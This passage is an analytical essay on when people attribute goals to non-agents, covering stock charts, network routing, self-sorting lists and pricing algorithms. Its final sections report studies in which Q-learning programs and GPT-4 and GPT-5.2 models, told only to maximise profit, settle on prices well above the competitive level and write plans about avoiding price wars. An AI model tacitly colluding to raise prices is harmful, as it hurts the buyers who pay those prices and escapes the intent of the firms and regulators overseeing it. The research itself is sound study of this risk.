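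Morris and colleagues found the reverse after falls, when agent metaphors made students expect further losses. The results may differ because a verb such as "dived" implies that the stock meant to go down, whereas an animal classifier doesn't indicate a direction. Readers then have to supply the goal, and presumably they assume that a stock wants to rise. If so, both results could involve thinking of a stock as an agent, but with different goals.

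Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010), in *Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”*, had people watch replays of market trading without a commentator. The replays came from experimental markets where some traders (insiders) knew in advance what the asset would pay. Coloured circles stood for offers to buy and sell (Bossaerts, Suzuki and O'Doherty, 2018, *Perception of intentionality in investor attitudes towards financial risks*). The replay stopped every five seconds, and people guessed whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same. They also watched Heider and Simmel's film in five-second pieces and guessed whether the two triangles would move closer together. People who did well at one task tended to do well at the other (r = 0.35, p < 0.05), but their scores on mathematics and logic made no difference.

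Bossaerts and colleagues conclude that people treat markets as agents with their own beliefs and aims, although they say that markets are not agents. The correlation doesn't quite establish this. The insiders were real people with real aims, so a good forecaster could have been working out what an insider wanted rather than attributing aims to the market. The correlation could also arise because both tasks involved predicting how circles and triangles on a screen would change.

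A second experiment avoids the first problem, because the researchers told participants that nobody had inside information. When prices rose far above what the asset was worth, participants showed more activity in a brain region that people use when thinking about other minds. This was especially true of participants who were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The activity followed irregularities in the timing of orders. Bossaerts and colleagues caution that the same region is active in tasks that involve no minds. Irregular timing, like upward movement, also suggests an agent but not a goal.

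In *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2021) come closer to testing whether the effect depends on a spatial picture. They showed 125 people the records of 60 short markets and asked them to forecast the asset's true value. The displays ranged from a still chart of prices to a moving one that included offers to buy and sell. With the still chart, skill at the Heider and Simmel task made no significant difference to people's forecasts. With the richest display, people who were good at the task forecast better when prices were close to the true value (p = 0.042) and perhaps worse when prices were far from it (p = 0.064). Neither result is significant after correcting for the number of tests.

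A richer, moving display may therefore encourage people to see intentions in a market. But all four displays included a chart, so the study doesn't show how people interpret a table. The students in the first study by Morris and colleagues saw only a finished line on paper, with no movement. If the chart mattered there, it was because a line can suggest a path someone has taken.

### A price that meets resistance

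Traders call an obstacle to a rising price a resistance level. It is a price at which a rise tends to stall, typically because many owners are waiting to sell there. A chart of a price that reaches such a level and eventually gets past it could be used to test both efficiency and equifinality, but the test would need careful design because a single price can't go around the level. A price rising from 96 to 104 must cross 100, unless it jumps over it between trades, so only the timing of its moves can vary. Several sellers' prices can also change in different orders, as they do when software sets them.

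The nearest equivalent of a detour on a price chart is a wait. Suppose a share opens at 96 and closes at 104, and owners have offered a very large number of shares for sale at 100. Buyers can push the price through 100 at once by purchasing all those shares, or the price can stay at 99 until the owners withdraw the offers. If the most efficient route is the one that requires buyers to purchase the fewest shares, waiting is more efficient. The pause would look pointless unless the chart showed the offers.

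To test efficiency, one group would see the price pause beneath the large block of offers, and a second group would see the same price line with the block at 110, out of the way. The block would then disappear for both groups. If the first group had taken 104 as the goal, they should expect the price to go straight there. The second group, like infants who saw a circle jump over nothing, should have no such expectation.

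A test of equifinality would have to place the block at 98, 100 or 102 on different days and move the pause to match, while the share still closed at 104. Comparison groups would see the same pause every day, or varied pauses followed by scattered closing prices. On some days the share should also open above 104, so that it has to fall to reach the goal. If it then opened at 107 on the test day, people who expected a rising trend to continue would forecast a close above 107, and people who had attributed a goal would forecast 104. The rating scale in the first study by Morris and colleagues couldn't have shown this difference, because it measured only whether people expected the trend to continue.

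The experiment would need a chart and a table but no commentator. It should ask for forecasts before asking whether the price was trying to do anything, so that the question doesn't influence the forecasts. Someone who knows a little finance may still forecast 104 without attributing a goal to the price, because they think the share is worth 104 and the price will settle there from either side, like a marble in a bowl. Forecasts made after the block has moved or gone would therefore be better evidence that people attribute a goal to the price than forecasts made after a new opening price.

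## Network routers and sorting programs that work around failures

Network routers and sorting programs take efficient routes and reach the same end in different ways when something fails. Engineers publish every step of the code, so we can compare the goal that the behaviour suggests with what the program does. We can't do this with a stock index because nobody can read the rule that moves it, so it is hard to disprove the belief that the Nasdaq is trying to rise.

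### Three routes from A to F

A router is a machine that passes messages on through a network. Suppose that six routers, A to F, have links that form three routes from A to F:

- A–B–D–F, which costs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- A–C–F, which costs 2 + 2 = 4
- A–E–F, which costs 3 + 3 = 6

Traffic from A to F takes the route of cost 3. If the link from B to D fails, the traffic switches to the route of cost 4, and if the link from C to F also fails, to the route of cost 6. Someone who saw only the traffic would see it reach the same end by three routes, each the lowest-cost route available at the time. So the network shows both efficiency and equifinality, and a new obstacle causes each change of route.

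In link-state routing, every router keeps a map of the whole network. *OSPF Version 2* (Moy, 1998) specifies one such scheme, Open Shortest Path First. Each router sends out a list of its working links and the weight assigned to each, and the others forward it until all the routers hold identical maps. Each router then runs Dijkstra's algorithm, starting from its own position.

Router A starts with a list of its neighbours: B at distance 1, C at 2 and E at 3. It repeatedly takes the nearest router off the list, makes its distance final, and adds that router's neighbours to the list or updates their distances if the new route is shorter. Taking B adds D at 2. Taking C adds F at 4, and taking D reduces F to 3. Taking E would put F at 6, so F stays at 3. When the list is empty, A stores the total distance and the first step for each destination.

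| Destination | All links working | B–D down | B–D and C–F down |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | go to B, cost 1 | go to B, cost 1 | go to B, cost 1 |
| C | go to C, cost 2 | go to C, cost 2 | go to C, cost 2 |
| D | go to B, cost 2 | go to C, cost 5 | go to E, cost 7 |
| E | go to E, cost 3 | go to E, cost 3 | go to E, cost 3 |
| F | go to B, cost 3 | go to C, cost 4 | go to E, cost 6 |

Under Moy's rules, A discards its old table after a failure and builds a new one from scratch, keeping a copy of the old one only to identify which entries have changed. It does not look for a way around the broken link, and the new table would be the same if B and D had never had a link. A also works out routes to B, C, D and E in the same way, whether or not anyone sends messages there, and F matters only when a message addressed to F arrives.

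If a message has already reached B when the link to D fails, B sends it back to A. B does this because it looks up F in its new table, which gives A as the first step and a total cost of 5.

The seven links can be up or down in 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and 65 of these leave some route from A to F. The calculation finds the route with the lowest total weight in all 65, though no engineer listed the routes in advance. It is a real example of the kind of device that Orseau and colleagues found hard to tell from an agent.

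The traffic may not look efficient to an observer who doesn't know the costs. Someone who counted links would think A–B–D–F wasteful, because the other two routes have only two links each, and might suppose that the traffic had some reason to visit D. The program can also vary its route when nothing has failed. If the link from C to F cost 1, two routes would tie at 3, and OSPF would divide the traffic equally between them. A router produces this free variation, which is like that of Csibra's box, by storing two first steps instead of one.

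### Counting to infinity

In an older method, distance-vector routing, routers have no map. Each tells its neighbours how far it is from every destination, and they add the cost of the link between them. Malkin (1998), in *RIP Version 2*, a standard for the Routing Information Protocol, gives the rule as

D(i, j) = min over k of [d(i, k) + D(k, j)],

where D(i, j) is the lowest cost from router i to destination j, and d(i, k) is the cost of the link from i to its neighbour k. If the links stay as they are, the estimates eventually settle at the correct values. With the same costs, traffic then takes routes as cheap as those under link-state routing, and an observer could not tell the two methods apart.

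A failure can reveal the difference. Suppose X, Y and Z stand in a line and each link counts as a distance of 1, so that Y is at distance 1 from Z and X, which goes through Y, is at distance 2. The link from Y to Z fails. Y then receives an outdated report from X that puts Z at distance 2. Y adds 1 and records a route to Z through X at distance 3. X sends its messages for Z through Y, so it has to accept Y's new figure and raises its own to 4. Y goes up to 5, X to 6, and so on, until the figure reaches 16, which the protocol treats as infinity. If each router reports every 30 seconds, this takes about three minutes. In the meantime, a message for Z would go back and forth between X and Y.

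In Malkin's own example, one router has a slow but working link towards the destination all along, but doesn't use it until the ninth round of reports because a neighbour keeps reporting a route that appears better but no longer exists. Malkin says a correct implementation would not do this, because the protocol includes safeguards. One safeguard makes a router report a destination as unreachable to the neighbour it would use to get there. This prevents loops between two routers, but loops among three can still form.

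An observer using only the teleological stance can't explain this behaviour. If the goal is to reach the destination and a link towards it is open, the traffic should take that link. To keep attributing that goal, the observer would have to attribute a false belief to X, such as that Y can still reach Z, and so adopt Dennett's intentional stance. The observer can make that description fit only by treating each entry in the routing table as a belief and the formula as the way beliefs change, which restates the mechanism in other words.

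### Whose goal the network serves

Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked on a network that could survive a war. His *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compared how well centralised and distributed networks would survive enemy attacks on their switching points, their links, or both. Each switching point would store an incoming piece of a message, work out the best route and quickly pass it on, which Baran called hot-potato routing (ibiblio, *Internet Pioneers*). He described the design problem as building very reliable systems from unreliable parts at the lowest cost (quoted in a blog post, *On Distributed Communications Networks*, 2015).

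The motive for such a network was political. Baran (1965) explained in *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* that American doctrine was moving from massive response, which required only an order to go, towards a more flexible response. The more flexible the response, the more communication had to survive an attack. Baran later recalled that in RAND's simulations the long-distance telephone service failed from collateral damage alone, because it depended on too few switching centres. He wanted a retaliatory force that could survive a surprise attack and respond in a controlled way, so that neither side had to keep its weapons on a hair trigger.

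The network is meant to deliver messages, keep working, and let the government keep control of its forces. Only the first of these purposes is visible in the traffic. Someone who saw the detours and concluded that the network wanted to survive would be attributing Baran's goal to the network. A router that calculates a route to F does nothing to protect itself, and it would calculate the same route whether or not the messages were military orders.

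The Internet activist John Gilmore's saying, "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it", attributes more to a network than Baran did. Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2021) traces it to a book by Howard Rheingold published in September 1993 and to *Time* magazine that December. Gilmore explained that he originally meant the software for Usenet, a system of discussion groups. If one machine dropped messages because of their subject, the messages would get past it by another route. He was also alluding to the way routers send messages around broken links. But he pointed out that routers redirect messages only if a censor shuts down a whole machine, not if it blocks messages selectively.

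We can see why from the map that link-state routers share. A machine shut down for political reasons disappears from the map just as a bombed one does, so in this narrow sense routers do treat censorship as damage. But a machine that keeps running and discards only messages about a certain subject still announces its links, so the map and the routing tables don't change. The routers fail to route around this censorship because their designers prepared them for broken links, not for working links that lose some messages.

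Gilmore also said that the saying had taken on a broader meaning. Internet users copy and republish material that someone threatens to suppress, and he thought the saying was truer than ever if the Net includes these people. But in that case, the goal of defeating the censor is theirs. The saying is also unreliable as a general prediction. *Censorship and Global Cyberculture* calls the picture of an unbounded Internet illusory and refers to numerous successes by censors that Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu have described.

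### How programmers write about programs

People who know every step of a program still describe it as if it had a mind. Malkin writes that routers "believe" reports and "claim" to have routes, and that two routers in a loop engage in "mutual deception". Enterprise Networking Planet's tutorial *Networking 101* explains the same failure by saying that one router believes the other. Malkin uses most of his mental words when explaining failures, which makes sense because a chain of errors is easier to follow as a series of false beliefs than as a series of table entries. But when he states the goal of a routing protocol, he says only that it is to supply the information that routing needs, and does not mention getting a message to F.

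Douce (2004), in *Metaphors we program by*, notes that programmers use metaphors throughout their work because some software is so abstract. Blackwell (2006), in *Metaphors we Program By*, studied these metaphors in the documentation for three standard collections of ready-made components in the programming language Java. The documentation ran to about 800, 5,500 and 20,000 lines. He analysed the first two collections by hand and counted words in the third by computer, then sorted the words by the metaphors they suggested.

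Blackwell had expected mainly spatial images and did find them, but mental and social language was at least as important. The documentation described components as knowing, assuming, intending and desiring things, and even as graceful or malevolent. In the 5,500-line collection, the writers addressed the reader directly only about ten times. More often they described what a component preferred or required, and Blackwell suggests that they were letting their code speak for them. If so, describing a component's wants may be a polite way for writers to express their own.

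His evidence is subjective, as he acknowledges. He classified the metaphors alone, and the automatic count took words out of context. For example, the count in an earlier version of the paper included "import" as an economic metaphor, although it is an instruction in Java. The study also covers only what people write, not what they predict.

Most of these components store lists, dates and settings, and don't work around obstacles. Programmers therefore don't need to see efficient detours or varied routes to describe software as having beliefs and intentions. The engineer's remark that a router is "trying to reach the server" is thus even weaker evidence that those two cues affected her.

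### Numbers that sort themselves

Normally, one program controls the whole list of numbers it sorts. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) adapted three well-known sorting methods so that each number had its own copy of a rule and moved itself. They wanted a very simple model of morphogenesis, the process by which an embryo's cells arrange themselves into the right anatomy.

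| Method | What a number can see | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Its two neighbours | Swaps left if it is smaller than its left neighbour, or right if it is larger than its right neighbour |
| Insertion | Everything to its left | Swaps left if everything to its left is in order and it is smaller than its left neighbour |
| Selection | The number at its target position, which is at first the far left | Swaps with that number if it is smaller; otherwise its target moves one place right |

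No number's rule includes a check that the whole list is in order, but every method sorted lists of 100 numbers. Bubble took 2,449 swaps on average and insertion 2,483, almost exactly the minimum for swaps between neighbours. A shuffled list of n numbers has on average n(n − 1)/4 pairs in the wrong order, which is 2,475 for 100 numbers, and swapping two neighbours can correct only one pair. Both methods use the fewest neighbour swaps possible because their rules allow only swaps that correct a pair.

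Zhang and colleagues created obstacles by "freezing" some of the numbers. In one version, a frozen number could not start a swap, but other numbers could still move it. In the other version, nothing could move it. When the sorting stopped, they counted errors, meaning numbers smaller than the one on their left. The averages over 100 runs were as follows.

| Frozen numbers | Bubble, others can move them | Selection, others can move them | Bubble, nothing can move them | Selection, nothing can move them |
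|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than lists under central control. This is an advantage of distributing the work, but it doesn't show that the numbers got around the frozen ones.

Under the bubble rule, a number can swap only with its neighbours, so nothing can pass a frozen number that can't be moved. We should expect the numbers on each side to sort themselves and stop, usually leaving one error on either side of the frozen number, or about two errors per frozen number, which is close to the reported averages. The numbers stop at the obstacle, as James's iron filings stop against the card. If other numbers can move the frozen one, its neighbours swap with it as usual, and there is again nothing to get around.

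Of these two methods, only selection can move a number past a frozen one, because it lets a number swap places with a distant one. It left about one error for each frozen number, as we would expect if all the other numbers were in order and only the frozen ones were out of place.

### A temporary loss of order

Zhang and colleagues' main claim about obstacles concerns what they call delayed gratification, which means moving away from a goal for a while in order to reach it later. They take this from James's contrast between Romeo and the filings. Their measure of order is the percentage of numbers larger than the one on their left, with the first number always counting as in order. When this percentage falls and then recovers, they calculate

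D = (rise − fall) / fall.

A caption in the same paper defines the index as the rise divided by the fall, which would make every value 1 higher than the formula gives. The reported averages for bubble sort fit the formula better, because under the caption's definition they would mean that lists typically regained only part of the order they had lost. That would be odd for lists that end up fully sorted.

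| Frozen numbers | Bubble | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

They recognise that something moving at random would also lose ground sometimes, so they checked whether the index rose with the number of obstacles. It did for bubble sort and insertion sort, but selection sort showed no clear trend. They conclude that bubble sort and insertion sort backtrack more when they meet defective numbers, and therefore that the backtracking is a response to the obstacles.

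There are two reasons to doubt this. First, most of the index is present even without an obstacle. This accounts for 0.24 of the 0.37 for bubble sort and 1.10 of the 1.19 for insertion sort. Second, the index doesn't measure how much a list backtracks. A fall of four points followed by a rise of six gives 0.5, while a fall of one followed by a rise of three gives 2. An increase in the index could therefore mean that lists backtracked less.

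A more basic problem is that the loss of order depends on how we measure order. Under either the bubble or the insertion rule, three swaps can put the numbers 2, 4, 1, 3 in order.

| List | Numbers in order by Zhang and colleagues' measure | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

By the measure in the middle column, the list gets worse before it gets better, although nothing is frozen. But the number of pairs in the wrong order, which is also the number of swaps between neighbours still needed to sort the list, falls with each swap. Every swap that the bubble and insertion rules permit lowers this count, with or without frozen numbers.

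Someone watching a graph of the first measure would still see dips and recoveries, and might well think the list was persisting despite difficulty. The problem of choosing weights in an abstract space is sharper here than with the routers. A list of numbers has several reasonable measures of distance from the end, and whether the observer sees a detour depends on which one the graph shows.

### Competence in any space

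Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University and one of the three researchers, had already argued for a broader view of such systems in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022). Fields and Levin propose that different forms of cognition share the ability to navigate a space, whatever kind of space it is. They also argue that people are much worse at recognising intelligence and agency in unfamiliar forms than in familiar behaviour.

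In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin illustrates the idea with a dog that must first move away from something on the other side of a fence to reach it. He thinks we can look for the same ability in gene activity, anatomy and physiology. His best example is planarian flatworms, whose heads burst when researchers put them in barium. The worms then grow new heads that tolerate it. They do this by raising or lowering the activity of a very small number of genes. Levin says nothing in the worms' evolutionary history prepared them for barium. If he is right, the worms overcame an obstacle that neither evolution nor an engineer had provided for, which is much better evidence of competence than a program sorting a list.

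In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), Levin also suggests why people might miss such cases. He writes that people are good at spotting intelligence in medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds through three-dimensional space, because our senses face outwards. If we could taste our own blood chemistry, he suggests, we would naturally recognise how cleverly our liver and kidneys behave. This fits the finding that people struggle to see a chase between the ends of lines. It fits less well with how readily market commentators and Java programmers use the language of agents for things that don't move, though their words alone are weak evidence.

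Fields and Levin are right that some routes through a space can be better than others even if the space isn't physical. But we can't identify competence from their proposal alone, because someone still has to choose the moves, the penalties for each move and the end state. Zhang and colleagues define a goal as a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite challenges. This definition avoids any assumption about consciousness, but it also covers a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom, at least after small pushes.

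### Local rules without a represented end

A sceptic can accept the results of the sorting experiments and still deny that the list had a goal. Each number follows a rule about its neighbours or about one position. The numbers stop moving once the list is sorted, but the sorted list does not guide any of the rules. Zhang and colleagues stress that the rules include no step for checking progress or whether a swap worked, and they call them "purely open-loop with no feedback". That is a slight overstatement, because each number makes a comparison before it moves, but nothing measures how far the whole list is from being sorted. Zhang and colleagues also describe real morphogenesis as a closed loop that reduces errors, so their model lacks the feature that makes the biological case persuasive.

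They reply that there is "no magic" in such behaviour, which follows from the rules, but that we may need other concepts to predict it. Judging concepts by whether they help us predict behaviour is fair, and close to Dennett's standard. But for the sorting lists, predictions based on the goal are often less accurate than those based on the rule. Someone who thought that a bubble-sort list was trying to become sorted, and could take detours, should expect it to get past an immovable number. The rule implies that it will get stuck, and the error counts suggest that it does.

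Some of their other experiments show how easily one could attribute the wrong goal. When half the numbers followed the bubble rule and half the selection rule, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster. The share of neighbours following the same rule rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where the two groups had different labels but the same rule. Zhang and colleagues write that such numbers behave as though they had a strong affinity for one another. They also give a plainer explanation, that numbers with the faster rule reach their places first and the others catch up. As the sorting finished, the clusters broke up and the share returned to 0.5. If staying together had been a goal, the numbers should have resisted this in some way.

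In another experiment, one group of numbers was sorted in ascending order and the other in descending order. The lists stopped changing when 42.5, 73.7 or 38.3 per cent of the numbers were in ascending order, depending on the combination of rules. Nobody intended these end states and no rule specified them, but the rules produced them in the same way as they produced a fully sorted list. Settling into an end state is therefore not enough for having a goal.

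The objection is weaker against link-state routing. The address of F is written on the message and stored in the map, so the end is more than an observer's description. The calculation compares whole routes, including ones no traffic ever takes, and selects the one with the lowest total metric. Someone who rejects Dennett's test and looks for a goal inside the system would find something like one in router A.

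But A represents only an address and a set of costs, and its calculation doesn't include whether a message arrives. If the machine at C stays connected but discards everything addressed to F, A's table doesn't change, and A keeps sending messages for F through C as long as that is the lowest-cost route.

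## Pricing algorithms that return to a high price

Researchers can test for equifinality by putting an obstacle in a system's way, such as a router's broken link or a sorting list's frozen number, or by pushing the system away from its end state to see whether it returns. Economists have done the second with programs that set prices. In simulated markets, two such programs settle on a high price, and when an experimenter forces one of them to charge less for a single period, both soon return to the high price. Many economists concluded that the programs had learned to punish each other for price cuts, but others have argued for several years that the return doesn't show this.

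### How a program learns a price

Q-learning is a trial-and-error learning method. A program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. Every period goes as follows.

1. The program finds the row for the present situation, which here means the two prices that the sellers charged last period.
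2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes it picks a price at random.
3. It receives a profit, and the new prices determine the next row.
4. It adjusts the one cell it has just used.

The adjustment is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the next row),

where α is the speed of learning and δ is the program's patience, meaning the weight on later profits. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell for cutting the price holds 6.40. The program tries the cut and earns 0.35, but the highest estimate in the next row is only 6.00. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 5.70), or about 6.35. So a cut that leads to bad periods gradually gets a lower estimate, although nothing in the table represents the other seller's plans. Random choices become rarer over time, until the program always charges the price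 with the highest estimate.

### Two sellers in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two of these programs compete. Each sold a product that cost 1 to make, and seller 1 sold the quantity

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The programs did not have this formula and could not communicate. They chose from 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. If the sellers competed only once, each setting the best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93.

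Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the experiment and stopped a session when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. That typically took hundreds of thousands of periods or more. They measured success by

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. In the version they studied most closely, Δ averaged 0.85. By the demand formula, competitive profit is about 0.22 per period and monopoly profit about 0.34, so the programs earned about 0.32 each, over 40 per cent more than under competition. With three sellers Δ fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

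The end state differed from session to session. Only about a quarter of the sessions ended with both sellers charging one constant price, and the level of that price varied. The other sessions ended with two different prices or a repeating cycle of prices.

### A forced price cut

Once the programs had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for one period, then let both follow their tables again. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, a cut to 1.58 had the following average effect, with profits calculated from the demand formula.

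| Period | Price of the seller forced to cut | Other seller's price | Profit of the seller forced to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| The cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| One period later | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.25 |

After that, both prices rose gradually, and in most cases they returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The seller gained about 0.03 from the cut but lost about 0.07 in the first period of low prices alone.

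If the goal is simply a price of 1.78, this route is wasteful, because both sellers could have gone straight back and each lost profit by not doing so. The circle that jumps when nothing is in its way is wasteful in the same sense. The sellers' route is efficient only if there is an obstacle that the price chart doesn't show, namely that each seller can gain by undercutting the other unless undercutting is punished. Economists have had a theory of this obstacle for decades, so they inferred a different goal, deterring price cuts, much as infants who saw a jump inferred a barrier behind a screen. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in using "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment.

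They also had evidence besides the return to a high price. The cut was unprofitable in over 95 per cent of cases. In about half the sessions, each program's pricing was a best reply to the other's, and on average a program gave up only 0.2 per cent of its profit by not playing a best reply. They also tested programs without the conditions that punishment requires. Programs without memory can't respond to a cut, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Later losses have little effect on programs that put little weight on the future, and when δ was 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next available one.

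After a small forced price cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs cut much further, to about 1.55. Calvano and colleagues thought this would be hard to explain if the prices were just returning to a resting point, since a marble nudged up the side of a bowl rolls back without first climbing higher. But a program's table can have very different entries for 1.74 and 1.78 simply because of the order in which the program tried things. The overshoot therefore rules out a smooth return to the resting point, but a badly filled table could still explain it.

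### High prices from unfinished learning

A program that has never properly tried undercutting may keep its price high because it lacks a good estimate of what a cut would earn. *Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) argues from simulations of battery operators that apparent collusion can come from such imperfect exploration rather than from sophistication. If so, better learners should eliminate it. *Collusion by mistake* (Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov) reports simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms did exploit the ones that seemed to collude.

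In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel also raise practical objections. They find that Q-learning reaches collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm. Competitors must also use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. They suggest that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this.

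The replies concern the mechanism more than the practicality. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found that prices fall to the competitive level if short-sighted programs also update their estimates for prices they did not charge. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, answered that programs which explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, found that they can also do so when sellers move in turn, provided there are few prices to choose from. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners charge high prices without punishment under some conditions and punish a single price cut for ever under others. So the dispute is about what the programs in these particular markets have learned, which we can't tell from a high price alone.

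### A forced price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price wars follow price rises as well as cuts. If the low prices after a cut were a punishment for cutting, we might expect a seller who raises its price to escape them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, confirmed the pattern in 1,024 pairs of programs trained in the same market. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other's price fell in 960 pairs, from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51, and then returned. An observer who thought the programs were trying to keep prices high would have predicted the opposite response.

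They also worked out where each pair would go from all 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same price or cycle. Calvano and colleagues had already found this in 92 per cent of their sessions, and took it to mean that the programs restart cooperation after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude nearly the opposite, that a pair's return after a price cut doesn't show that the programs responded to the cut if every situation leads back to the same place.

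To see how much of the return came from learning, they filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers. These untrained pairs still returned exactly to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials. The trained pairs did so in 99 per cent of trials and took about 5 periods, compared with 14 for the random pairs. With two fixed tables, only 225 situations are possible, so the prices must eventually repeat, and often they can settle into only a few patterns. Returning to earlier prices after a disturbance is therefore weak evidence of a goal, at least when the number of possible situations is small.

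Two pricing programs can return to the high price from any starting prices and still punish undercutting. Suppose there are only two prices, and each program charges the high one if both charged the same price last period and the low one otherwise. If one program undercuts the other, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one.

| Last period | Next period | The period after |
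|---|---|---|
| high, high | high, high | high, high |
| low, high | low, low | high, high |
| high, low | low, low | high, high |
| low, low | high, high | high, high |

This pair returns to the high price from every situation, but its punishment can still deter undercutting. If a seller earns 3 a period when both prices are high, 4 when it undercuts, 1 when both are low and nothing when the other undercuts it, then undercutting once earns 5 over two periods (4, then 1), while keeping the price high earns 6. Undercutting every time averages 2.5 a period, so a patient seller can't gain by it. In Werner's (2025) experiment, reported in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, the most successful algorithms learned a strategy of this family, called win-stay lose-shift.

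Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that a single forced price cut usually loses money, as it did in 92 per cent of their pairs. But the best possible plan of cuts, which they calculated against each program's fixed table, raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more. On their account, the high price lasts because once the programs stop making random choices, neither tries the more profitable plan.

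This is the strongest evidence against the punishment reading, but it is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that in half their sessions neither program could gain from departing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation tested one departure at a time, whereas Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best reply. Training also differed. Most of the newer pairs trained for a fixed two million periods. Only five trained until they were stable, as in the 2020 study, and in those the possible gain was 10.4 per cent. The newer tests also kept patience at 0.95, so they don't explain why profits collapse when programs care less about the future.

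In both teams' experiments, the high price was an end state of the particular pair of programs, and this matters more for goal attribution. When Calvano and colleagues gave each trained program a new partner, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 and recovered only after tens of thousands of periods of further learning. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off, prices fell from 67 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13 per cent. Someone who said that one program was trying to keep prices high would be wrong about how it behaved with a different rival. The learning rule does contain something like an end, namely profit, but it doesn't specify the high price, just as the rules the numbers followed didn't specify the sorted list.

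### Language models that set prices

A Q-learning program leaves only its table to inspect, but a language model can write down what it is doing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in essentially the same market for 300 periods. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating or retaliating. Each copy received the recent prices and its own sales, and wrote plans that it could read in the next period.

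Prices rose above the competitive level without long training, and how high they rose depended a good deal on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, the average price over the last 50 periods was about 1.69. When they instead repeated the importance of profit, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues reran the second version with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and the average price was 1.79, roughly 70 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price.

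The model's written plans seem to include a reason for its prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model may, however, write a reason that has no influence on its price. Fish and colleagues tested this by resetting the simulation, erasing the model's notes and replacing its plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039, or about 5 per cent of the monopolist's margin over cost. When they used a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain both a rise and a fall, so the plan affects the price, though modestly.

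The evidence that these models punish each other is weaker. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a price 0.10 lower in one period was associated with a rival's price about 0.01 lower in the next, and the link was even weaker under the other instructions. These correlations come from ordinary play, not from forcing one model to cut its price. Fish and colleagues also told some models to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Less patient Q-learners had charged lower prices, but here the average price hardly changed (1.685 against 1.689), and the models mentioned price wars more often in their plans. Perhaps the instruction was too vague, or the models may keep prices high for a reason that has little to do with weighing future losses.

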